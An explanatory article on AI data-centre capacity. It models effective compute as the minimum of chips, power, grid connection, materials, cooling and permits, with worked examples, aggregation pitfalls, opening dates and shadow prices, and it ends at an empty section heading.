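# Effective compute as the minimum of chips, electricity, grid connection, materials, cooling and permits

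## What effective compute means and what an AI data centre needs to run

Companies train and run AI models on thousands of specialised processors, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), installed in data centres. A GPU can run only when its data centre has enough electricity, equipment to deliver it, cooling and legal permission to operate. Chips and sites are not always ready at the same time. In August 2026 Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing arm, expected to receive about $5 billion worth of Nvidia's GB300 server racks, with roughly $3 billion more to follow each month. TechSpot's *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout* (2026) describes the internal emails, seen by Business Insider, that contain these figures. Some of the company's American sites lacked the power to switch the racks on, so finished machines went into warehouses. Some sites had spare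 floor space and lacked only electricity, according to Infobae's *Amazon guarda en depósitos servidores de IA por USD 5.000 millones* (2026).

Amazon defended the practice of keeping finished hardware close to its destination. IBTimes UK's *Amazon Is Buying Billions in AI Chips It Can't Turn On* points out that the emails do not establish that every incoming rack is idle, or that Amazon has no plan for them. But a rack adds no computing capacity while it sits in a warehouse, whatever the reason. The industry calls such hardware "dark GPUs". Singh (2026), in *Explained*, applies the term to any chip that a company has bought but cannot switch on or fully use, whether the cause is missing electricity, unfinished infrastructure or a flawed system design.

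Effective compute is the computing capacity that can actually run at a given place and time. It equals the lowest of six limits, set by chips, electricity, grid connection, materials, cooling and permits. Each limit is the amount of compute that one requirement would allow if nothing else were scarce. The lowest is the binding limit, and each of the others has slack equal to the amount by which it exceeds the binding limit. A site with chips for 100 units of compute and electricity for 60 can run at most 60, and its chips have 40 units of slack.

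### Two meanings of the term

Researchers who study AI progress usually define "effective compute" differently, as the physical computation that goes into a model multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated this efficiency from more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months.

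Their definition starts from the number of parameters in a model, N, and the amount of training data, D. Training takes roughly C = 6ND operations. Better algorithms make a model perform as though it had more of both, so Ho and colleagues multiply N by exp(α′(Y − Y₀)) and D by exp(β′(Y − Y₀)), where Y is the year, Y₀ is a reference year, and α′ and β′ are rates of algorithmic progress. Putting the enlarged values back into 6ND gives

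C_eff = C × exp((α′ + β′)(Y − Y₀)).

If the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every eight months, a training run on the same chips for the same number of hours counts as eight times the effective compute two years later.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, expresses effective compute as training compute multiplied by a "compute efficiency gain". Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply the idea to running models as well as training them, and multiply the quality of the algorithms by the compute available for inference (the work of answering users). *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), which considers the measure for use in AI regulation, notes that effective compute has a value only relative to a chosen model and a chosen test of performance.

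Physical effective compute needs no reference model. It rises when a new electrical transformer lets idle racks start up, but not when a training method improves. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses "effective compute capacity" in a similar sense, to mean the amount of compute that available infrastructure can support. Physical compute is also one of the factors multiplied to give algorithmic effective compute, so a shortage of electricity can limit both. From here on, "effective compute" has only the physical meaning.

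### From the factory to the first computation

A GPU starts as a pattern that a fabrication plant prints and etches onto a silicon wafer. The plant cuts the wafer into dies, and the working ones go to packaging. There, machines mount the processor next to stacks of high-bandwidth memory on a base whose fine wiring connects them. A processor without this memory cannot do useful AI work, so a shortage of processors, memory or packaging capacity limits how many chips can be finished.

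An assembler then builds the packaged chips into servers and the servers into a rack. Nvidia's GB300 rack holds 72 GPUs and 36 conventional processors, requires liquid cooling and can draw up to 142 kilowatts, as IBTimes UK reports from Nvidia's documentation. A rack in a traditional data centre might need 25 to 40 kilowatts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the race to rebuild AI data centers* (2026). An older hall may therefore have room for the new rack but be unable to supply enough power for it. AWS used to take ownership of racks only on delivery to a data centre. Under its "Early Rack Receipt" process it takes ownership earlier, which secures scarce hardware and explains why the company has owned racks it had nowhere to plug in.

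Work at the site must begin well before the rack arrives. The developer obtains land and planning permission, applies for environmental permits and asks the electricity utility for a connection. The utility studies whether its network can carry the load and what it would have to add. Builders put up the hall and a substation, where transformers reduce the high voltage of the transmission line to a level the site can distribute. Switchgear, a set of heavy switches and circuit breakers, directs the current and cuts off faults. Batteries supply power for the seconds between a power failure and the start of the backup generators.

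Cooling needs its own plumbing. Liquid flows through metal plates on the chips, absorbs their heat and transfers it to a second circuit, which releases it outdoors. The final step is commissioning, in which a crew fills the cooling loop, checks it for leaks, tests the electrical equipment under load and checks the network before any real computing jobs run.

In *Counting Real AI Capacity*, the technology analyst Bajarin (2026) counts fourteen gates between a GPU order and billable compute. He writes that a campus can have its GPUs, racks, transformers and substation and still earn nothing because the cooling loop has not passed its first fill, or because the only crew able to certify the rack is on another job. Work on the hardware and the site proceeds in parallel, and computing cannot start until both are finished.

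### Units of computing and electricity

A floating-point operation (FLOP) is one elementary calculation, such as an addition or multiplication, on numbers in the format computers use for fractions and very large values. FLOP per second measures speed, while a count of FLOP measures an amount of work, such as a whole training run. *Position* (2026), a paper on the energy cost of running language models, lists a peak of about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in a common 16-bit format for Nvidia's H100, the usual reference GPU. That figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips zeros that fall in a set pattern. On ordinary "dense" arithmetic, the peak is close to 10¹⁵. Real jobs run slower still because chips spend some of the time idle until data arrives.

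An H100-equivalent expresses any AI chip's speed as a multiple of one H100's. Epoch AI counts the roughly 800,000 TPUs (Google's own AI chips) that Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026 as 2 million H100-equivalents, or about 2.5 per chip. Such conversions depend on how speed is measured. spiceoogway's *Supply Capacity Model* (2026), produced by an automated analysis pipeline, uses dense 16-bit peak speed and notes that correcting for memory speed would lower the training figure by 10 to 15 percent per chip. Comparing a sparse figure for one chip with a dense figure for another introduces an error of a factor of two.

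Electricity can be measured as power or as energy. Power is the rate of supply, and one megawatt (MW) is enough for about 750 American homes on average, according to the Los Angeles Times. A megawatt-hour (MWh) is the energy that one megawatt delivers in an hour. A GB300 rack that drew its full 142 kilowatts (0.142 MW) for all 8,760 hours of a year would use 0.142 × 8,760, or about 1,244 MWh. Dividing a year's energy use by 8,760 gives the average power. *Position* converts the 415 million MWh that the world's data centres used in 2024 into an average of about 47,000 MW this way.

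A data centre can have enough megawatt-hours over a year but too few megawatts at the hour of highest demand. During training, thousands of chips start and stop work together, and their power demand can spike far above its average. Cruzes (2026) observes in *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* that operators therefore have to size their infrastructure for the peak and leave part of the grid capacity unused.

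Only part of the power that enters a data centre, called IT power, reaches servers and network equipment. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of the facility's total power to its IT power, so a perfect site would have a PUE of 1. At a PUE of 1.25, a 100 MW facility has 80 MW of IT power, enough to run about 560 GB300 racks at full draw and nothing else.

PUE leaves out electricity wasted after it reaches the servers. TechRadar's *Data centers use as little as 60% of power consumed* reports an Nvidia executive's estimate that 20 percent of each gigawatt a data centre takes in goes to cooling, power distribution and conversion, which corresponds to a PUE of 1.25. By the same estimate, another 10 percent goes to badly configured racks, failures and restarts, which PUE doesn't count. GPUs also use only part of the power that reaches the IT equipment. Singh cites an Epoch AI estimate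 that they account for only about 40 percent of a frontier AI data centre's electricity use at peak. Dividing a site's megawatts by the wattage of a bare chip would therefore greatly overstate how many chips the site can run.

A power plant generates electricity, and a grid connection lets a particular site draw it. A region may have spare generation but no line or substation able to deliver it to a new campus. Sampsa Samila of IESE Business School says in Live Science's *What's the biggest bottleneck to building better AI?* that the shortage is of "reliable, firm capacity at the right place and the right time", not of total energy supply.

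Some operators generate electricity on site, on their own side of the meter. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) defines a site's available power as the sum of grid supply, on-site generation and battery output. These sources can be added because a megawatt from one can replace a megawatt from another. Effective compute is the minimum of the six limits because a surplus in one, such as cooling, cannot make up for a shortage in another, such as power.

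### The six limits

- Chips: the AI processors that manufacturers have made, packaged with memory and delivered in complete servers with their network equipment.
- Electricity: the generating capacity, on the grid or on site, that can supply the data centre when it needs power.
- Grid connection: the lines, substation capacity and utility approval that let the site draw power from the grid. The process of obtaining them is interconnection, and on-site generation can reduce the need for it.
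- Materials and construction: the transformers, switchgear and other equipment, the building itself, and the workers who put them in place.
- Cooling: the rate at which the site can remove heat. Almost all the electricity that enters a server comes out as heat, so every megawatt of IT power needs about a megawatt of heat removal.
- Permits: the legal permissions to build and operate, including planning approval, water rights and emissions permits for generators. Local opposition acts mainly through this limit.

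A shortage belongs on the list of limits on effective compute only if it can keep compute from running. Bajarin contrasts a shortage of transformers, which keeps a data centre offline, with more expensive copper foil, which only raises the cost of a circuit board.

The limits also affect one another. Cruzes describes how denser racks produce more heat in less space, the heat dictates the cooling method, and the cooling method determines water use, so demand for compute can lead to the need for a water permit. The limits also vary by place. Paul Ryan, an executive at the equipment maker Vertiv, told TechRadar that some locations have power but no permit, others offer a quick permit but have no power, and some have both but are so remote that equipment can barely reach them.

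### Other published lists

Several rules of this kind have been published, and no single list of limits is standard. *Position* uses only two quantities, computing throughput and delivered power. It converts both into tokens (the small pieces of text that a language model produces) per second and takes the smaller. A calculator for a Stanford course uses four: chips, memory bandwidth, energy and networking. Its makers call it a pedagogical toy. It is flawed because it compares growth rates rather than amounts, and the slowest-growing input may still be abundant.

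Lists for a single site or region differ. Cruzes defines the feasible region for AI infrastructure by energy, carbon emissions and water. A 2024 Amazon document quoted by Fortune (2024) listed power, zoning and permitting, water, and labour, but not chips, as obstacles to the company's growth in the Americas. The consultancy Bain (2025) grouped the obstacles to new data centres into four areas, including power supply, construction services and "compute enablers" such as GPUs.

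Most of these items fit within the six. Memory and networking belong with chips, and labour belongs with construction. Water belongs with cooling if the shortage is physical, or with permits if it is legal. Carbon is a constraint where regulators enforce limits on it, and it then belongs with permits.

Money is not a separate limit here because it acts through the six limits, by paying for chips, power plants and transformers. The *Supply Capacity Model*, however, treats capital as a separate limit, alongside chips, power and data centres, and in its base case capital is the binding limit until 2036. An automated pipeline produced that model, so it is weak support for a forecast, but it shows that the choice of limits can change the result. The six limits describe how much compute could run if buyers were willing to pay for it, but not whether they will be.

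## How the minimum is calculated

At time t, effective compute at a site is

C_eff(t) = min(C_chips, C_electricity, C_grid, C_materials, C_cooling, C_permits),

where each term in the brackets is the compute that one limit would allow at that moment. Nobody can compare the terms until they share a unit. Chips come as a count, a grid connection in megawatts and a cooling plant in megawatts of heat. A permit comes in whatever the regulator chose to restrict, which may be the site's load, the hours a generator may run or the water the site may take. The common unit here is the H100-equivalent.

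### Converting each limit into H100-equivalents

Chips are the easiest to convert into H100-equivalents. In its *Methodology*, Epoch AI multiplies the number of chips by the peak speed of each in 8-bit arithmetic, without sparsity, and divides by 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, the figure for one H100. Its database lists one site at 5.04 × 10²⁰ operations per second, which comes to about 254,700 H100-equivalents.

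Converting a limit in megawatts into a number of GPUs requires knowing how much power the site must set aside for each GPU. Epoch AI estimates this for Nvidia's GB200 systems by multiplying the GPU's rated power by three factors: 1.53 for the conventional processors and networking parts in the server, 1.14 for switches and management machines outside the servers, and 1.4 for cooling, lighting and electrical losses when the site is at its peak. Their product is 2.44, so a GPU rated at 1.2 kW needs about 2.9 kW at the site boundary. Of every 100 MW entering the site, about 41 MW reaches GPUs, 22 MW goes to the other parts of the servers, 9 MW to the remaining IT equipment, and the rest to cooling, lighting and losses. These factors come from reference designs for a single product, and real sites vary.

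Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues (2026), in *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers*, modelled power supplies for AI training sites across the continental United States. Their standard unit is a node of eight H100s with a measured maximum draw of 8.5 kW, or 1.06 kW of IT power per GPU. They size the power system by multiplying the maximum IT load by the site's 99th-percentile PUE, which is exceeded in only 1 percent of hours, and adding a 5 percent margin. A site with 100,000 GPUs then needs about 131 MW, or 1.31 kW of facility load per GPU.

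A limit on the whole facility's load therefore converts at 1.31 kW per H100, and a limit on IT load at 1.06 kW.

### A worked example

A hypothetical site has 100,000 H100s. The region can generate 150 MW for it, and the utility has approved a 100 MW connection. The transformers, switchgear and building can handle 120 MW. The cooling plant can remove the heat from 95 MW of IT load, and the permit allows a facility load of 110 MW.

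| Limit | What the site has | Power per GPU | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 100,000 H100s | n/a | 100,000 |
| Electricity | 150 MW | 1.31 kW | 114,500 |
| Grid connection | 100 MW | 1.31 kW | 76,300 |
| Materials and construction | 120 MW | 1.31 kW | 91,600 |
| Cooling | 95 MW of IT load | 1.06 kW | 89,600 |
| Permits | 110 MW | 1.31 kW | 84,000 |

The grid connection is the binding limit, so the site can run about 76,300 of its GPUs and the other 23,700 stay off. Cooling has slack, even though its 95 MW is the smallest number in the list, because 95 MW of IT load corresponds to about 117 MW of facility load.

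If the utility raised the connection to 130 MW, it could supply 99,200 GPUs, but the permit would still limit the site to about 84,000. Of the extra 30 MW, the first 10 would add about 763 GPUs each, which is the connection's shadow price in this example, and the other 20 would add none. To run all 100,000 GPUs, the developer would also need a larger permit, more electrical equipment and more cooling.

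The formula can account for on-site generation by adding it to both the electricity and grid connection limits. Gas turbines behind the meter increase the generation available, and their output doesn't have to pass through the utility's connection. With 20 MW of turbines, the original site has an electricity limit of 170 MW and a grid connection limit of 120 MW, so the 110 MW permit is again the binding limit. A battery counts in the same way, but only for as long as its charge lasts.

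### Why the conversion factor moves

The result depends heavily on the power assumed for each GPU, and published figures differ. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts the H100 at 1,453 watts of IT power, 37 percent above the figure from Newkirk and colleagues. Epoch AI takes the server's specified 1,275 watts per GPU and adds 14 percent for equipment outside the server, while Newkirk and colleagues start from the highest power draw of a node in use.

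Epoch AI also assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for most others. With its figures, the invented site's 100 MW connection would support 57,400 H100s at a PUE of 1.2 and 49,200 at 1.4. The connection is still the limit, but effective compute is as much as a third lower than in the table. Measured draw is the better guide for an existing site, but the specification is safer for a planner who has to guarantee that nothing trips.

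Newer chips change the factor more. Epoch AI gives the GB200 2,090 watts of IT power per GPU and counts each GPU as 2.53 H100-equivalents. One megawatt of IT power therefore supports about 1,210 H100-equivalents of GB200s, against 690 of H100s. The same cooling plant, connection or permit allows about three-quarters more compute with GB200s than with H100s. A power limit expressed in H100-equivalents is therefore hard to interpret unless the chip is named.

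Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates the compute at Google's Omaha campus at 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW of IT power in September 2026, and projects 904,000 on 395 MW in the third quarter of 2028. Compute would grow by a factor of 4.5 while power grows by two-thirds, because compute per megawatt would rise from about 840 to about 2,290 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that hardware efficiency improves by roughly 40 percent a year across the industry.

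The operator has some choice too. Ardestani, Piga and colleagues (2026), in *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster*, describe how Meta planned a 150 MW site that holds 83,000 GB200s. Their rule for the number of GPUs is itself a minimum:

N(p) = min(P_total / g(p), N_max).

Here p is the power cap on each GPU, P_total is the IT power budget and g(p) is the power the site must reserve per GPU, including its share of everything else. N_max is the most GPUs the site could hold for other reasons, such as floor space or the number of ports on the network switches. The reserve is

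g(p) = (p + P_fix/n_r + P_net) / δ,

where P_fix is the power of a rack's other parts, n_r the number of GPUs in the rack, P_net the network power per GPU and δ an adjustment of about 0.9. Dividing by 0.9 raises the reserve by 11 percent. That is odd, because the reason given for δ is that components rarely peak together, which would justify a smaller reserve.

A lower cap slows each GPU but leaves power for more of them, so the planners maximised N(p) × f(p), where f(p) is the performance of one GPU at cap p. The best cap was 80 percent of the maximum, or 960 watts instead of 1,200. Performance falls more slowly than power in this range because the GPU's memory runs at full speed down to about 1,000 watts, losing 15 percent of its speed by 800 watts, and the time a GPU spends exchanging data with others hardly depends on its cap. This assumes that power is the binding limit. If N_max binds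 instead, the site has power left over, and the operator can gain performance by raising the cap until the spare power is used up or the chip reaches its maximum.

### The token production function

The six-limit formula gives the hardware that can run. *Position* carries the calculation on to output, using two limits:

Q = min(K_eff / c_tok, P_IT / e_tok) × U.

Q is the number of tokens produced per second, and the other terms are as follows.

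- K_eff is the computing throughput of the chips in FLOP per second, after losses from unavailable hardware, inefficient software and waiting for memory.
- c_tok is the computation needed for one token, in FLOP. For a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, it is about twice the number of parameters.
- P_IT is IT power in watts.
- e_tok is the energy needed for one token in joules, where a joule is one watt for one second. *Position* takes 3 to 4 joules as typical of a model with 65 billion parameters.
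- U is the share of the physical ceiling that becomes real output, after queues, uneven demand and capacity held in reserve. It usually lies between 0.3 and 0.7.

Each fraction is a ceiling on output. A site with 80 MW of IT power, running a model that needs 3.5 joules per token, has a power ceiling of about 23 million tokens per second. If power is the lowest ceiling and U is 0.5, the site produces 11.4 million tokens per second. The comparison is fair only if answer quality and response speed are held fixed, since a smaller or slower model could produce more tokens from the same power. *Position* presents the rule as a short-run approximation, for periods when nobody can redesign the hardware to trade computation against electricity.

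The two ceilings are equal when

P_IT / K_eff = e_tok / c_tok.

*Position* defines ρ as the energy the site can supply for each FLOP its chips can perform, and ρ* as the energy each FLOP of the workload requires. Power is the limit when ρ is below ρ*, and the chips' computing capacity is the limit when ρ is above it.

*Position* applies this to one H100 in an appendix. The workload needs 3.5 joules and 4 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, so ρ* is 8.75 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per FLOP, which the paper rounds to 9. The chip draws about 700 watts and has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, so ρ is 0.7 picojoules per FLOP and the chip is power-bound. But in real use, memory delays and small batches of requests can cut throughput to between a fifth and a tenth of the peak. The paper concludes that this raises ρ to the same order of magnitude as ρ* and makes the H100 compute-bound.

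The chip's category does depend on how one measures compute, as the paper argues, but a five- to tenfold cut in throughput is not quite enough to change it. That cut raises ρ to between 3.5 and 7 picojoules, still below 8.75. A power limit of 700 watts allows 200 tokens per second and the peak speed allows 2,500, so throughput would have to fall by a factor of 12.5 before compute became the binding constraint. The appendix also describes the model as 65-billion-class, but its figure for c_tok implies 200 billion parameters. With 65 billion, throughput would have to fall 38-fold.

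The two ceilings are also equal by definition if P_IT is a single chip's draw, K_eff is the throughput that chip achieves when fully powered, and e_tok is the energy per token measured on the same chip. Both ceilings then restate how many tokens the chip produces per second. The test becomes useful when P_IT is the power the site can supply and K_eff is the realised throughput of all the chips it holds, powered or not. For example, a site with 1,000 identical chips and power for 600 has a ρ of 0.6ρ*, so power binds. *Position* recommends realised throughput as the default for K_eff, with peak throughput reported only as an upper bound.

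### Counting a limit or a loss twice

Listing the same limit under two inputs does not change the minimum. If a late substation transformer limits a site to 76,300 GPUs, an analyst can enter 76,300 under both grid connection and materials, and the result will still be 76,300.

Deducting the same loss twice changes the answer. The 1.31 kW per GPU in the worked example already includes cooling and conversion losses. Dividing the 100 MW connection by a PUE of 1.24 to get IT power, and then by 1.31 kW, would give only about 61,600 GPUs, which is about a fifth too low. A similar error is possible with the token production function. *Position* puts memory delays into K_eff and queues into U so that each loss counts once. It also includes regulatory friction in U, so an analyst who adds a permit to the minimum has to remove its effect from U.

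The same evidence can also be used to calculate two limits. For many sites, nobody outside the company knows the number of chips, so Epoch AI counts cooling units in satellite images, estimates the IT power they could support and infers the number of chips from that. This gives a reasonable estimate of a site's compute, but it can't serve as a chip limit separate from the cooling limit, because the two will agree however many chips the company has installed.

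Epoch AI also estimates that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 need about 30 gigawatts (GW, thousands of megawatts) of power. This figure measures demand, since it is each chip's rated power multiplied by the number sold and then by 2.5 for overheads. If it were used as the electricity limit, that limit would always match the chip supply exactly, and no power shortage could ever appear.

Separate sources are worth the effort because an error in one estimate could change which input is the binding limit. Epoch AI has six estimates of total power for the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, which Oracle and OpenAI are developing. They range from 139 to 190 MW per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. Where Epoch AI could check its cooling model against another estimate, the model gave between 77 and 118 percent of the reference value. In the worked example, an error of that size in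 the cooling figure could make cooling the binding limit.

### Adding across sites

The minimum has to be calculated for each site before the sites are added together. Suppose site A has 100 MW of power and chips that need 50 MW, while site B has 50 MW of power and chips that need 100 MW. Each site can run only 50 MW of chips, so the total is 100 MW. Adding the two sites' power and chips first would give 150 MW of each, and the minimum would wrongly come out as 150 MW.

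The sum of the sites' minimums is never larger than the minimum of their summed limits. The two are equal only if one limit is the lowest, or tied for lowest, at every site. National estimates that compare all the chips in a country with all its data-centre power therefore give an upper bound. The gap closes if owners can move the surplus. In the example, moving half of B's chips to A would let the two sites run 150 MW. A company can't move a substation or a permit, but it can move racks if the other site's floor, power supply and cooling suit them.

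The same loss occurs inside a building. Baxi, Cummings and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rack Placement in Large-Scale Data Centers*, studied how Microsoft assigns new racks to positions on the floor. In one of their examples, two rows of racks each have 40 watts to spare. A new rack that needs 80 watts fits in neither row, although the room has 80 watts to spare in total. In another, the spare power serves a row that is already full, while the row with an empty position has no power left.

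Backup arrangements reduce the usable total further. Each rack draws half its power from each of two supplies, and if one fails, the other must temporarily carry the whole load. A row may therefore have enough space and power for a new rack when both supplies are working, but not enough power if one fails. In the paper's example, a failure would put 200 watts on a supply that can carry only 180. Microsoft began using placement software based on this work in March 2022, and Baxi and colleagues estimate that it cut stranded power, the capacity that no rack can use, by 1 to 3 percentage points.

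Some limits are shared by several sites and apply to their combined total. If A and B both depend on one power plant with 80 MW to spare, together they can run only 80 MW, even though each could reach 50 MW alone. Crediting the whole plant to each site would count it twice. Meta's site has similar limits nested within it. Power passes from main switchboards to smaller switchboards and then to panels that feed the racks, and the load under each device has to stay within that device's rating. The panels under a switchboard may have a higher combined rating than the switchboard itself, so adding up their ratings can overstate the available power.

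Adding the minimums also assumes that the parts can work independently. In large-scale training, thousands of GPUs exchange results at each step, so the fastest must wait for the slowest. Ardestani and colleagues found that if racks manage their own power separately, a few slow racks delay the entire job. When a power device nears its limit, Meta therefore lowers the power caps of all the GPUs on that device together. If half the GPUs in a job have to run at 80 percent of full speed, the whole job may run at close to 80 percent, whereas adding the two halves would give 90 percent.

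### Nameplate, peak and average power

Saying that a data centre "uses 100 MW" can refer to several quantities. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) defines the main ones. Nameplate capacity is the IT load that the building's electrical systems can serve. Interconnection capacity is the power the owner requests from the utility for the whole facility, plus a margin. A server's rated power is the maximum on its specification sheet, and its average power is its mean draw over a year.

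Epoch AI's specification figure for an eight-GPU H100 node is 10.2 kW, while Newkirk and colleagues give a maximum of 8.5 kW and an average of 7.3 kW during training. A site with 81 MW of IT power has room for about 63,500 H100s by the specification figure, 76,200 by the maximum and 88,800 by the average. A site planned on the average would overload whenever its nodes reached their maximum together.

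PUE also has a peak and an average. Smith and colleagues estimate an average of 1.145 for American facilities that served AI equipment in 2024. Dividing 100 MW by that average gives 87 MW of IT power, while dividing it by Epoch AI's peak value of 1.4 gives 71 MW. Cooling uses the most electricity on the hottest days, which limits how many chips a site can run without interruption. At Meta's site, each main switchboard had about 2.7 MW for IT equipment and 0.3 MW for cooling and other mechanical systems. In summer, the mechanical load briefly exceeded the planners' estimate.

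Average power depends on the work as well as on the machine. Smith and colleagues calculate it as

average power = operational power × utilisation + idle power × (1 − utilisation).

The report assumes that servers draw 20 percent of their rated power when idle and that training servers work 80 percent of the time. It projects that servers answering users will work only 20 percent of the time by 2030, because operators must install enough of them for the busiest hours. If a working server draws 80 percent of its rated power (a round number for illustration), a 10.2 kW server averages 6.9 kW in training and 3.3 kW when answering users, but it needs the same grid connection for both. In one of the report's scenarios for 2030, servers that answer users draw more power when idle and work more of the time, which raises electricity use by a fifth without changing the capacity needed.

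Estimating the size of a connection from annual energy use requires an assumption about what share of their connection capacity data centres use on average. Smith and colleagues put that share at around 50 percent, but say it is poorly documented. Their central forecast of 649 million MWh for American data centres in 2030 equals an average draw of 74 GW, which implies 148 GW of interconnection capacity at that share. Epoch AI, which tracks 99 AI sites with a combined facility capacity of 20.4 GW, says that average draw is typically 60 to 80 percent of capacity. The two percentages have different bases, because Smith and colleagues measure against the connection, which includes redundancy, and cover data centres of every kind.

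In the six-limit formula, it is safest to compare the maximum load per GPU with the power dependably available at the worst hour. Averages are suited to calculating fuel use, electricity bills and emissions.

### The latest completion date

The same rule works for dates, with a maximum in place of the minimum. Until the grid connection is live, C_grid is zero, and so is effective compute, however many chips are on site. A site therefore opens on the latest of its completion dates:

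T_open = max(T_chips, T_electricity, T_grid, T_materials, T_cooling, T_permits).

Suppose a developer has its permit after 12 months, its chips after 18, its building, equipment and cooling after 24, and its grid connection after 60. The site can't open until the grid connection is ready in month 60, so a six-month delay in cooling wouldn't change the opening date. Chips that arrive in month 18 would sit unused for three and a half years, and newer chips will outperform them by then, so the developer should order them later or find another source of power.

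These durations are realistic. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. Newkirk and colleagues use two years for a solar plant with batteries and two and a half to five years for a grid connection, depending on the state. Their connection times come from power plants waiting to join the grid, so the wait for a data centre may differ. Chips add a shorter delay. Epoch AI assumes that a chip is working one and a half to six months after Nvidia records its sale.

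When tasks run in parallel, only the longest counts toward the total time, while the durations of tasks that must follow one another add up. The estimate for gas power from Newkirk and colleagues includes both kinds of task. They allow 36 months for turbine delivery and 40 months for building a simple plant, and assume that 30 percent of the building work, or 12 months, has to wait for the turbines. The other 28 months of work can be done before the turbines arrive, so the total is 36 + 12 = 48 months. If the turbines came six months sooner, the plant would be ready six months sooner. But if delivery took less than 28 months, construction would determine the completion date, and speeding up delivery further would not help.

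Most large sites open in stages, and each stage can start only when its last required input is ready. If the developer in the example installs solar panels and batteries that can reliably supply 50 MW by month 24, about 38,200 GPUs can start then instead of waiting for the grid. In month 60, the 100 MW grid connection raises total supply to 150 MW, and the site can grow to 84,000 GPUs, the limit set by the permit.

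## Why the tightest limit sets the total, and what loosening it is worth

A GPU needs set amounts of power, cooling and electrical equipment. Economists call this fixed-proportions, or Leontief, production, after Wassily Leontief, who won the 1973 Nobel Prize in economics for a method of tracing what each industry buys from the others (Nobel Prize press release).

### Recipes, crops and bottlenecks

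In his prize lecture, *Structure of the World Economy*, Leontief (1973) compared an industry's input requirements to "cooking recipes". Each recipe is a list of technical coefficients, the amounts of each input the industry uses to make one unit of output. In his example, the industry that extracts raw materials uses 0.3372 units of other goods and 0.2867 units of labour per unit of output. He made up these numbers but kept them to a realistic order of magnitude. If the industry can't change this recipe and has 33.72 units of goods and 57.34 units of labour, it can make only 100 units of output, which leaves half of its labour unused.

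If each unit of output needs an amount a_i of input i, and x_i is the amount available, then

output = min(x₁/a₁, x₂/a₂, …, xₙ/aₙ).

The 1.31 kW of facility load that each H100 requires is a coefficient of this kind. Leontief allowed coefficients to change. In one projection from 1970 to 2000, he assumed that labour productivity would triple, cutting every labour coefficient to a third, while the other coefficients stayed the same.

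Agricultural chemists had found a similar rule more than a century earlier. It is usually credited to Justus von Liebig, but van der Ploeg, Böhm and Kirkham trace it to Carl Sprengel in *On the Origin of the Theory of Mineral Nutrition of Plants* (1999). In 1828 Sprengel wrote that a plant that needs 12 substances will not grow if one is missing, and will grow poorly if there is too little of one. Liebig's version of 1855, the law of the minimum, has three parts. Soil that lacks one necessary constituent is barren for the crops that need it. If atmospheric conditions are equal, yields rise in direct proportion to the mineral nutrients in the manure. Adding more of these nutrients to soil already rich in them has no effect.

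An 1863 Spectator review of Liebig's *The Natural Laws of Husbandry* described another of his principles, that a nutrient counts only if it is in a form plants can use, which makes a chemical analysis of the soil a poor guide to its fertility. Similarly, the number of chips sold is a poor guide to effective compute because some of those chips are in warehouses.

The physicist Eliyahu Goldratt applied the idea to factories in his novel *The Goal* and called the result the theory of constraints. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare quote two of its maxims: "An hour lost at a bottleneck is an hour lost for the entire system" and "An hour saved at a non-bottleneck is a mirage."

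The slides give the example of a factory in which every product passes through three departments. Department A can handle 100 units a week, B 75 and C 110, so the factory makes 75. Each unit earns a profit of $100. Spending $100,000 on B would let it handle another 25 units a week and save $20,000 a year in labour. B's manager, who counts only the labour saving, expects to recover the money in five years. But the factory gains 25 × $100 × 52, or $130,000 a year, from the extra output, and recovers the $100,000 in eight or nine months. A and B can then each handle 100 units a week, so spending more on B alone would not increase output.

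Systems Playbook's *The Goal* lists the five steps of Goldratt's method as identify, exploit, subordinate, elevate and repeat. At a data centre short of grid capacity, the operator would identify the grid connection as the constraint, get as much computing as possible from each megawatt, and fit other work around the connection ("subordinate"). It would then pay to enlarge the connection and check what limits computing next. In the MIT slides, the factory releases material only two weeks before the bottleneck will need it. A developer that times its chip deliveries to match its power supply follows the same rule.

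### Deriving the shadow price

Suppose a site runs N GPUs, each of which needs a_i of input i. The site wants the largest N for which a_i × N is no more than x_i for every input. If p_i is the shadow price of input i, measured in GPUs per unit, then at the best N

p_i × (x_i − a_i N) = 0 for every input, and a₁p₁ + a₂p₂ + … + aₙpₙ = 1.

The bracket is the slack in input i, and p_i must be zero when that slack is positive. The sum on the right means that the inputs one more GPU needs are together worth exactly one GPU. If only the grid connection binds, all the other prices are zero and the connection's price is 1/a, or 763 H100s per megawatt in the earlier site example.

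At a rental price of $2.40 per GPU-hour, 763 H100s running all year would earn about $16 million. A megawatt of electricity for the same year costs about $660,000 at 7.5 cents per kilowatt-hour. A company that already owns idle chips, and could rent them out every hour of the year, can therefore afford to pay many times the price of electricity for the permission and equipment to draw it.

When two limits tie, neither has a single shadow price. Suppose a site's connection and its permit both allow exactly 100 MW. Raising only one adds no GPUs, while cutting either by a megawatt switches off 763. The site gains GPUs only if the utility and the permitting authority both allow more power. The equations above require the two shadow prices to add up to 763 GPUs per megawatt but allow any split between them, so they don't determine how much of the gain is due to each limit.

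### Scarcity prices in a model market

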